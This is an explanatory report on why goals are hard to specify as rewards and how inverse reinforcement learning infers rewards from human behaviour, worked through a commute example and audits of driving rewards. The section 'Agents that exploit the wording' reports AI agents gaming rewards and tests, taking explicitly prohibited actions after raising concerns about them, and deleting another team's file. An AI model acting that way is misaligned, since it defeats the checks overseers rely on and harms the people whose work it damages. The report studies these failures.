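# Goals too complex to write down, and whether they can be inferred from human behavior

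## What does reinforcement learning assume about goals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's behavior, often that of a person who is good at the task, and infers a reward that would explain it. Researchers use it for tasks that nobody can fully describe as a reward, such as driving, even though millions of people can do them.

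### A drive across town

Suppose a car has to get from a house to the railway station every morning by one of two routes. The main road has two stretches of six minutes each. The back lane has a four-minute stretch, then a six-minute stretch that runs past a school. Just before the station, the lane meets a level crossing, where the barrier is down one morning in five and adds five minutes to the trip.

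To give this task to a reinforcement learning program, a designer first describes it as a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model of the task. The model lists the states the car can be in, such as being on a particular stretch of road or waiting at the barrier, and the actions it can take in each, such as turning into the lane. It also gives the probability of moving from one state to another. At the end of the lane, the car has a 0.2 chance of having to wait at the barrier and a 0.8 chance of reaching the station. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Finally, the model includes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step. Here the designer subtracts one point for every minute.

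Real systems use much the same layout. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats road segments as states and turns as actions, and its model of the road network has 200 million states.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. "Always take the main road" is a policy, and it earns −12. "Always take the lane" earns −10 on four mornings out of five and −15 on the fifth, which averages −11. Training is meant to find the policy with the highest expected total, so the agent learns to take the lane.

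Many tasks have no natural end, and then a plain sum of rewards could grow forever. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\beta^t$. With $\beta = 0.9$ the main road comes to $-6 + 0.9 \times (-6) = -11.4$. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's objective as

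$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $V(s)$ is the best expected total that any policy can reach from state $s$. (Every trip to the station does end, so the sums below leave the discount out. The Google Maps model leaves it out too.)

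If somebody then points out the school and the designer takes off a further five points for driving past it, the lane falls to −16, the main road stays at −12, and the agent learns to take the main road. The learning algorithm is the same in both cases. It had no way to determine that a school matters more than a minute of travel, so the designer had to include that in the reward.

### The reward goes in at the start

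The equation behind most of these algorithms makes the same point. It is called the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

In words, the best total from here is the reward for the next step plus the discounted best total from wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible next states $s'$. For the trip to the station, one can solve the equation on paper by starting at the station and working backwards. Solving it gives $V$, from which one can work out the best policy. The designer has already supplied the reward $r$ on the right-hand side.

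Learning by trial and error does not change this. Q-learning, a standard method, needs no map of the town. It keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r(s,a) + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and the one based on the latest step, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the update closes. The algorithm again receives the reward $r$ from outside.

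Such an agent discovers its reward in the sense that it may start out not knowing which streets are slow and learn this only by driving them. But the rewards it receives come from a rule that somebody fixed beforehand. If the designer forgot about the school, even a million trips down the lane will teach the agent only that the lane is faster.

For some tasks this hardly matters. In chess, everyone agrees that the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that play against themselves have used it to surpass the best human players. Rawat and Rust contrast chess with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, an example from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what number the robot should get for a decent scrambled egg. Choosing rewards for driving is much closer to this problem than to choosing them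 for chess.

Introductions to reinforcement learning mostly pass over the problem of designing a reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, observe that these introductions often treat the function as "given and fixed". By their count, the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has four paragraphs on designing a reward when no measure of performance is already known. The convention is useful because researchers who accept the same reward can compare learning algorithms without arguing about what the task is. But a better algorithm cannot repair a bad reward. Knox and colleagues explain that different performance measures generally rank policies differently, so even a perfect optimizer will generally find the wrong policy if it is given the wrong measure. Their audit of published rewards for self-driving cars found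 such flaws in nearly all of them.

### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a Markov decision process whose reward function is unknown. The inputs are the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by a person doing the task. The output is a reward function that accounts for the demonstrations.

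Suppose an observer watches a neighbor travel to the station every morning for a month, and the neighbor always takes the main road. If only minutes count, the lane scores better on average, −11 against the main road's −12. So if the neighbor is choosing well, avoiding something about the lane must be worth at least a minute. Suppose the observer has measured only one other feature (a property of a route), which is whether it passes a school, and the lane does. Then the neighbor's reward function must subtract at least one point for the school. It could also subtract two points or fifty, because the neighbor would behave the same way.

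The inference depends heavily on the assumption that the neighbor is choosing well. Every IRL method needs some such assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their actions, which this report calls a behavioral model. In the example, the model is that the neighbor knows both routes and picks the better one.

A program can also copy the neighbor without inferring any reward, which is called imitation learning. Rawat and Rust point out that it can learn a policy directly from enough pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the actions were good ones. But the learned policy may not work when something changes. "Turn right at the end of the street" is no help once the neighbor wants to go to the hospital, whereas a dislike of long trips and of passing schools applies to any destination. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote the first paper on IRL algorithms, called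 the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

Google's 200 million road segments also made it impractical to store a policy for every possible destination in a table. A table of rewards needs roughly one entry for each pair of state and action, while a table of policies needs that many entries for each destination.

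A reward function transfers well to new settings if it is the right one, but Rawat and Rust warn that a reward inferred from city traffic may reflect facts about the city as well as the driver's preferences. A car that maximizes it could then drive well in the city but fail in the country.

### Economists and engineers got there first

Inferring goals from behavior is a much older idea than machine learning. In the 1930s and 1940s, the economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference. A shopper who buys tea when coffee was equally affordable has revealed a preference for tea, and an economist can build a theory of demand from such choices without asking the shopper anything. IRL still draws on this approach. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites Samuelson, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed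 Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) has the term in its title. But unlike a single purchase, a drive involves a long series of choices, and each turn makes sense only in light of the turns that follow.

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán studied the sequential version in 1964. Control engineers design systems that keep a machine on course while minimizing "cost", their term for reward with the sign flipped. Kálmán started instead with an existing controller and asked whether there was a cost for which it would be optimal. His answer covered linear systems with quadratic costs, and the problem became known as inverse optimal control.

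The corresponding work in economics is called structural estimation, which means fitting a model of people's underlying preferences and beliefs instead of only summarizing what they do. John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, applied it in 1987 to a maintenance manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines. In an MDP, the best policy normally picks a single action in each state, so two people in the same state should do the same thing, but real people don't. Rust accounted for this by assuming that each person also sees something the observer cannot, so a choice that is fully rational given what the person sees looks partly random to the observer.

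According to Rawat and Rust, the economic and machine learning literatures had separate origins and converged on similar mathematics. The Google Maps paper oversimplifies a little by presenting all this as a single problem that Kálmán proposed and others later renamed.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), a three-page conference paper, brought the question to machine learning in July 1998. Unusually for a paper on learning algorithms, it cites studies of why horses switch from a trot to a gallop and how bees forage, along with Rust's work on whether people behave as the Bellman equation requires. These citations fit Russell's suggestion, reported in the 2018 survey, that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could supply computational models of human and animal behavior, because such models are hard to specify by hand.

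Two years later, Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They defined it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", so from the start it made the strongest possible assumption about behavior, that it is optimal. Their scientific motive was to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is maximizing. Their practical motive was that an agent needs a reward function to do a task well, and a skilled person's behavior may be the best place to get one. Learning a skill from an expert in this way is called apprenticeship learning.

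### Performing well and knowing what someone wants

These two motives set different standards of success. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir distinguish cases where knowing the rewards is "a goal by itself" from learning a policy from an expert. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) notes that most recent algorithms at the time served apprenticeship learning, which is "less concerned about the actual reward function". According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the inferred preferences must match the expert's real intentions if the purpose is to understand what a person wants, but if the purpose is imitation, they only need to help the machine imitate.

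A machine can perform well even if it learns the wrong reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves this, assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper uses driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Its algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though "we may never recover the expert's reward function". For example, if the reward depends only on minutes on the road and schools passed, a car that matches the expert on both earns the same total, whatever weights the expert gives them.

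A false reward can produce the right behavior until circumstances change. Suppose the neighbor has nothing against driving past schools but has never heard of the lane. An IRL program that assumes he knows both routes will infer a penalty for passing the school, say five points. A car that maximizes this reward takes the main road every morning, as he does, so it succeeds by the standard of performance. Then the main road closes for repairs, leaving the lane, which takes 11 minutes on average, and a detour of 14 minutes. The car scores the lane at −16 and the detour at −14, so it takes the detour. The neighbor would have wanted the lane if he had known about it. Watching more of his ordinary commute would not have exposed the error in the reward.

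Economists tend to need the second kind of success, because they want to know what people would do, and how well off they would be, under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behavior gave almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do, so Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They concluded that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on gasoline could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If the estimated preferences are wrong, the claim about who is better off is unsupported, even if the model fits past car sales well.

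The most ambitious use of IRL would be to teach machines human values. Owain Evans and a co-author note in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, that several people, most notably Russell, have proposed this. For this purpose too, a reward that reproduces the neighbor's commute but gets his reasons wrong would be a failure.

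## Why is it so hard to write the goal down?

In the trip to the station, the designer took off five points for driving past the school, but nothing in the example justified that number. A five-point penalty means that keeping one car away from the school is worth five minutes of a commuter's time. With a penalty of half a point, the car would have driven past the school. A real driving reward needs a number like this for everything that matters on the road.

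### What a driving reward has to cover

Knox and colleagues describe four difficulties, starting with the number of things to measure. For driving, their list includes progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car. The designer has to find a measure for each and combine them into a single number.

Even progress is hard to measure. The share of the route covered, an obvious measure, gives the same average of 0.5 to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Obeying the law is even harder to measure, because fines, hours in court and time in jail have no common unit. A car that brakes later than its passengers expect can also frighten them without putting them in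 danger, and a count of collisions will miss that.

One proposed remedy is to express everything in money. US government agencies already do this for small risks of death. In 2020, for example, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Using money would give everything the same unit, but someone would still have to decide what dollar value to put on frightening a passenger.

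A driving reward also has to serve many people who want different things. The school penalty makes the commuter's trip longer, and the children's parents would probably set it higher than the commuter would. Manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents have interests too, and the right balance may differ between regions, or for the same car in different places.

Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure which of two rewards better fits the interests of the people affected. In practice, designers train a car on a reward and watch how it drives, so it is hard to tell whether a fault comes from the reward or the learning algorithm.

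The remaining difficulty is a temptation. Much of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the car arrives or fails to. If the agent gets its only meaningful reward after twenty minutes, it has trouble working out which of its thousands of actions helped. So designers add small rewards along the way for behavior that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the center of the lane. This is called reward shaping. The standard textbooks advise against paying for means instead of ends, and it is easy to see why: a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. (Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best behavior unchanged, as a later section explains, but a designer has to construct them deliberately.)

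### Nineteen published rewards

To see how researchers had coped with all this, Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They took every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from venues that specialize in self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten had fully described its task. They also devised eight sanity checks that anyone can apply to a reward function:

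| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not just for results |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other scores higher |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favors driving even at an unacceptable crash rate |
| Loopholes | The trained car misbehaves in a way that earns points |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the score |
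| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the car drove well |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task, such as when a trip ends |

A failure on any of the top four reveals a fault in the reward, while the other four only give a warning.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded heuristics, and two more arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying in the center of the lane, one for overtaking, and one for steering straight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a heuristic takes some judgment, but one team had itself reported that its cars, in a racing game, took poor lines around the track partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

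To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through a trip with a car that stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per meter and, by their estimate, subtracts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely. On a one-kilometer trip, the car that crashes halfway gains 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 501, while the parked car gets 0.

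### How much crashing a reward allows

The other two rewards do rank the parked car above the crash, but that leaves open how much risk of crashing they tolerate. Suppose a car can either stay parked or attempt a trip that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash. At some value of $p$, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point, the two options have the same expected total $G$:

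$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, is for a car that has to get through an intersection. It gives 1 point for reaching the other side, takes off 10 for a collision, and takes off 0.01 for every fifth of a second. That looks reasonable. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, so it earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway across earns $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$. A car that never moves loses 0.01 a hundred times before the 20-second limit, which comes to −1. Putting these into the equation gives

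$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

So a car that crashes on about one crossing in six scores the same as a parked car, and one that crashes on one in seven scores better. A crossing is about 20 meters long, so the break-even rate is one collision every 0.11 kilometers.

The penalty of about 10 should be compared with 1.8, the difference in reward between crossing successfully and standing still. At that ratio, it takes only five successful crossings to offset a crash. The fault is easy to overlook because a penalty ten times the size of the prize sounds strict.

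The stricter reward, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, has its indifference point at about one collision per kilometer. Under this reward, a car is acceptable even if it crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, who crash roughly once every 2,000 kilometers by Knox and colleagues' estimate. To hold the car at the intersection to even the drunk teenagers' crash rate, the designers would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000.

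A penalty that large creates a problem early in training. The agent crashes all the time, so it may learn never to move, which is the right choice while it drives that badly. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

These were research rewards for simulated cars, one of them in a racing game, and nobody was about to use them on real roads. The calculations also assume certain distances and speeds, and they leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used. But changing an assumed distance by a factor of two or three would not close a 2,000-fold gap.

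### Weights are still set by hand

Later driving rewards have much the same structure. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers add the terms together unweighted, which formally treats a smooth ride as equal to avoiding a collision. Others weight them, usually by hand. Nine papers leave out comfort. The simplest safety terms give the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None of the rewards adapts to context, such as the weather or the change from a city street to a highway.

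The review covers several of the papers that Knox and colleagues had audited, so it is a poor measure of progress since that audit. But it does show that the tools for checking a reward had hardly improved. Abouelazm and colleagues found no general framework for validating rewards apart from the eight manual checks, and they consider it impractical to look for loopholes by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

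A planner from September 2026 has a better formula, but its designers still chose the numbers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, built a system called EMPlan that chooses among 256 candidate paths. It predicts several scores between 0 and 1 for each path and combines them as

$$R = 0.1\log S_{\text{human}} + 0.5\log S_{\text{collision}} + 0.5\log S_{\text{road}} + 1.0\log\frac{5S_{\text{progress}} + 5S_{\text{time}} + 2S_{\text{comfort}}}{12}$$

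Here $S_{\text{human}}$ measures resemblance to human driving, $S_{\text{collision}}$ is high if the car causes no collision, $S_{\text{road}}$ is high if it stays on the drivable surface, and $S_{\text{time}}$ is high if it keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision. The logarithms prevent good progress from making up for a crash, the trade that spoiled the CARLA reward. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, so good progress cannot add points, and a collision score near zero sharply lowers the total.

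The designers chose the weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 themselves. EMPlan scores 89.6 on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, where human drivers score 94.8. But people wrote NAVSIM's scoring formula too. It uses the same weights of 5, 5 and 2 for progress, time gap and comfort, and Chen and colleagues chose EMPlan's weights with that formula in mind. On comfort, EMPlan scores 100.0 and human drivers score 99.9. Passengers might disagree, and the comfort formula probably misses much of what makes a ride pleasant.

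### Agents that exploit the wording

When an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because they imply that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimized a flawed reward function. In the best-known example, from 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The point of the game is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20 percent more than human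 players on average.

A language model can pick up habits from its reward in the same way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI had used a reward model, a learned function that scores the model's answers, to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit.

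Most current evidence concerns language models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which such agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. The estimates are too rough to rank the best models reliably, since Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between the best and the worst.

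Badly written goals can't explain all of this cheating, because the models faced the same scenarios and several hardly cheated at all. Much of the difference in cheating rates must come from the models and how their developers trained them.

Some cases do resemble the forgotten school. In Gray Swan's tests, one agent's stated goal was to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A human colleague would have understood that other people's work was off limits.

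In other cases the goal is clear but the scoring is easy to fool. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 report by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. METR suggests the difference arose because the model could see the entire scoring function on the second set. NIST, the US standards institute, treats such "task loopholes" as a problem for anyone who designs tests. They can inflate a model's test results, but the model learns to cheat only when the loophole is in the reward used to train it.

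Agents sometimes break rules even when they are written down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside a test's permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and it had not prompted any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions anyway. Adding to the instructions may not help. Rogero reproduces an experiment by METR in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt and 80% of the time with "Please do not cheat" added. Telling it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%.

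Training is a likely reason that agents cheat even on well-described tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and Rogero notes that its results suggest reinforcement learning is associated with higher rates of cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found that a model trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm then cheated much more on tasks where it did serious harm. An agent may therefore cheat on a new task because its training rewarded cheating. The badly written goal is then in the training, and rewriting the instructions for the new task will not fix it.

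### Leaving one thing out

A boat going in circles is harmless, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that the same kind of error could be disastrous in a powerful system. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user asks for her to end up far from it. The gas main explodes and hurls her body through the air. If the user also specifies that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves others that the user hasn't thought of, because what the user wants depends on nearly everything the user cares about.

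Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving a single human value out of a machine's goal can ruin the outcome, even if all the others are included. In one example, a machine that had every human value except the desire for variety might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

The argument is that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula captures them, and fragile, meaning that a formula with a piece missing can lead to a worthless outcome. Complexity would be less of a problem if an incomplete goal still delivered a roughly proportional share of what people want, but an optimizer will give up any amount of something the goal omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. Under the first version of the station reward, the car went past the school to save one minute on average, and it would have done so to save one second.

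Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all the attributes. They derive the conditions under which optimizing the incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad. The result depends on those conditions, especially that the optimization never stops. They also show that the person can do better by updating the reward along the way.

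Katja Grace objects to the word "fragile" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Yudkowsky's examples set one component of value to zero, which says little about what happens if every component is slightly off. A face without a nose looks monstrous, Grace points out, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never forget the nose. This is a good reply where a machine learns its goal from plenty of data. It is much weaker for goals that people write by hand, because designers do leave things out entirely, as the nine driving rewards without a comfort term show. (Written principles for language models, a subject for a later section, fall somewhere in between, since the model has already learned a lot about what the words mean.)

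For many tasks, a rough proxy is enough. A route planner that counts only minutes suits most people on most days. What it leaves out does limited damage, because it can choose only among existing roads and the driver can ignore its advice. Designers can also correct the proxy when they see it fail. Knox and colleagues learned from eight research teams how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the terms and weights until the car drove acceptably. They found no driving agent that had gone as badly wrong as the boat, and they suspect that this trial and error is the reason.

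They still count trial and error as a warning sign. It fits the reward to the situations and the learning algorithm that the designers happened to try, and the car will later drive in other situations. Designers probably also train the final version for longer than the ones they tested, which gives it more time to find any remaining loopholes. And the method works only because designers can recognize bad driving when they see it, even though they could not list beforehand everything that makes it bad.

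## How can a machine infer a reward from what people do?

Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". They pointed out that it is much easier to show a young adult how to drive than to explain the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms also learn from demonstrations, in this case recorded trips.

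These algorithms differ mostly in how they handle two difficulties. Many rewards fit the same behavior, and people are too inconsistent for any reward to fit their behavior perfectly.

### The widest margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, begins by finding every reward under which the observed behavior is optimal. Under such a reward, the action the person took in each state must lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives this condition from the Bellman equation in a few lines.

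A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition, because it makes every action equally good. (*Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, leaves this as a puzzle for students.) To choose among the rewards that meet the condition, Ng and Russell's algorithm maximizes the margin by which the person's choices beat the next-best alternative, minus a penalty for large rewards. The penalty tends to leave the reward at zero in most states.

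Choosing the reward with the widest margin breaks the tie, but the margin isn't evidence about the person. The neighbor always chose the main road (12 minutes, no school) over the lane (11 minutes on average, one school). The weights need a cap, because doubling them would otherwise double the margin. If their squares can add up to at most 1, the widest margin comes from a reward of +0.71 for each minute and −0.71 for the school. This reward implies that the neighbor likes spending more time on the road, though nothing he did suggests that. Minutes get a positive weight only because the main road takes longer, so rewarding them widens its lead over the lane.

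### Matching the driver's totals

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right weights and looked for a policy that matches the expert's feature totals, which is enough to perform as well as the expert. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the average totals that a policy $\pi$ produces, such as 12 minutes and no schools. With weights $w$, the policy earns $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. For any weights of length 1 or less, the gap between the policy and the expert's policy $\pi_E$ satisfies

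$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \right| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E) \rVert$$

Their algorithm still uses the margin, but only to find a policy with matching totals. It would run as follows on the neighbor's commute, leaving out the discount and the rescaling of features. The 14-minute detour, which passes no school, is now also an option.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy, say the lane.
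2. Find the weights under which the neighbor beats the lane by the widest margin. These are again +0.71 per minute and −0.71 for the school.
3. Train a policy on those weights. It takes the detour, which offers the most minutes to enjoy.
4. Find the weights under which the neighbor beats both the lane and the detour by the widest margin. These are −0.32 per minute and −0.95 for the school.
5. Train a policy on the new weights. It takes the main road, its totals match the neighbor's, and the algorithm stops.

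The policy is right, and the weights no longer oddly favor traffic. But the final weights make avoiding the school worth three minutes, while the neighbor's behavior only shows that it is worth at least one minute. The three-minute figure comes from the length of the detour, because the margin is widest when the main road beats both alternatives by the same amount.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops. With $k$ features, the numbers of rounds and demonstrations it needs both grow roughly as $k \log k$. If the true reward also depends on something the features leave out, the resulting loss is at most proportional to the part left out.

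Now suppose that the neighbor takes the lane one morning in four, for no visible reason. His averages become 11.75 minutes and a quarter of a school. No single route has those averages, so the algorithm can only match them with a mixture of policies, in effect by tossing a weighted coin each morning. In a whole city, many mixtures would have the same averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that Abbeel and Ng had offered no way to choose among them.

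Inconsistent behavior is an even bigger problem for the margin approach. No reward makes the neighbor's mixture better than both the main road and the lane, so the widest possible margin is zero, and setting every weight to zero achieves it. A 2006 method called maximum margin planning allows a reward to violate the margin, with a penalty. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues write in their 2026 textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, that this can produce informative weights even when the expert is imperfect. But the method still assumes that the demonstration should score higher than every alternative, and it doesn't model how often a person will fall short.

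### Better options more often, but not always

Ramachandran and Amir supplied such an account in 2007. Their behavioral model, now known as Boltzmann rationality, gives every action some probability and gives better actions more of it:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\kappa Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that follows from an action, as in Q-learning, and $\kappa$ is a rationality coefficient. If one route is better than another by one point, a driver picks the better route half the time with $\kappa = 0$, about 73% of the time with $\kappa = 1$, and more than 99% of the time with $\kappa = 5$. When $\kappa$ is positive, large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

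With a probability for each action, one can apply Bayes' theorem. The method starts with a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible each reward is before seeing any behavior, and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. This gives a probability for every possible reward instead of selecting a single one.

Suppose the neighbor takes the main road twenty mornings in a row, each minute of travel subtracts one point and $\kappa = 1$. If the school penalty were one point, the two routes would be equally good, and a run of twenty would have a probability of about one in a million. With a penalty of five points the probability is 70%, and with fifty it is almost 100%. So the data all but rule out a penalty of one but barely distinguish five from fifty. That choice depends mainly on the prior, which has to be stated explicitly. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran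 and Amir showed Ng and Russell's margin algorithm of 2000 to be equivalent to finding the most probable reward under one particular prior, which assumes that most rewards are near zero. Anyone who used the algorithm was therefore making that assumption, perhaps without knowing it.

The drawback is computing time. To find the probability of a demonstration under a candidate reward, the program must first work out the best plan for that reward. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the basic method does this at every step, possibly thousands of times.

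### Three roads from A to B

Another, subtler problem with assigning probabilities one action at a time is that equally good paths can get different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 start along the same street and split later, while path 3 is separate from the start. The driver at A therefore has two equally good options, and each gets 50%. The shared street's 50% is then divided evenly, so paths 1 and 2 get 25% each, while path 3 gets 50%. On the way back from B to A, the percentages are different, although the roads are the same.

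The distortion can even make the worst path the most likely. If path 3 is half a point worse than the others and $\kappa = 1$, it gets 38% and the other two get 31% each. The distortion also leads to wrong inferences about rewards. If real drivers spread themselves evenly over the three paths, a program that uses this model will infer that path 3 is 0.69 points worse than the others, because the model predicts that half the drivers would take path 3 if all three were equally good. This apparent dislike of path 3 comes entirely from the layout of the junctions.

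Maximum entropy IRL, the solution that Ziebart and colleagues proposed, gives probabilities to whole paths:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature totals, and $\theta$ the weights, so $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the path's total reward. Dividing by $Z(\theta)$, the sum over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities, so each of the three roads gets a third.

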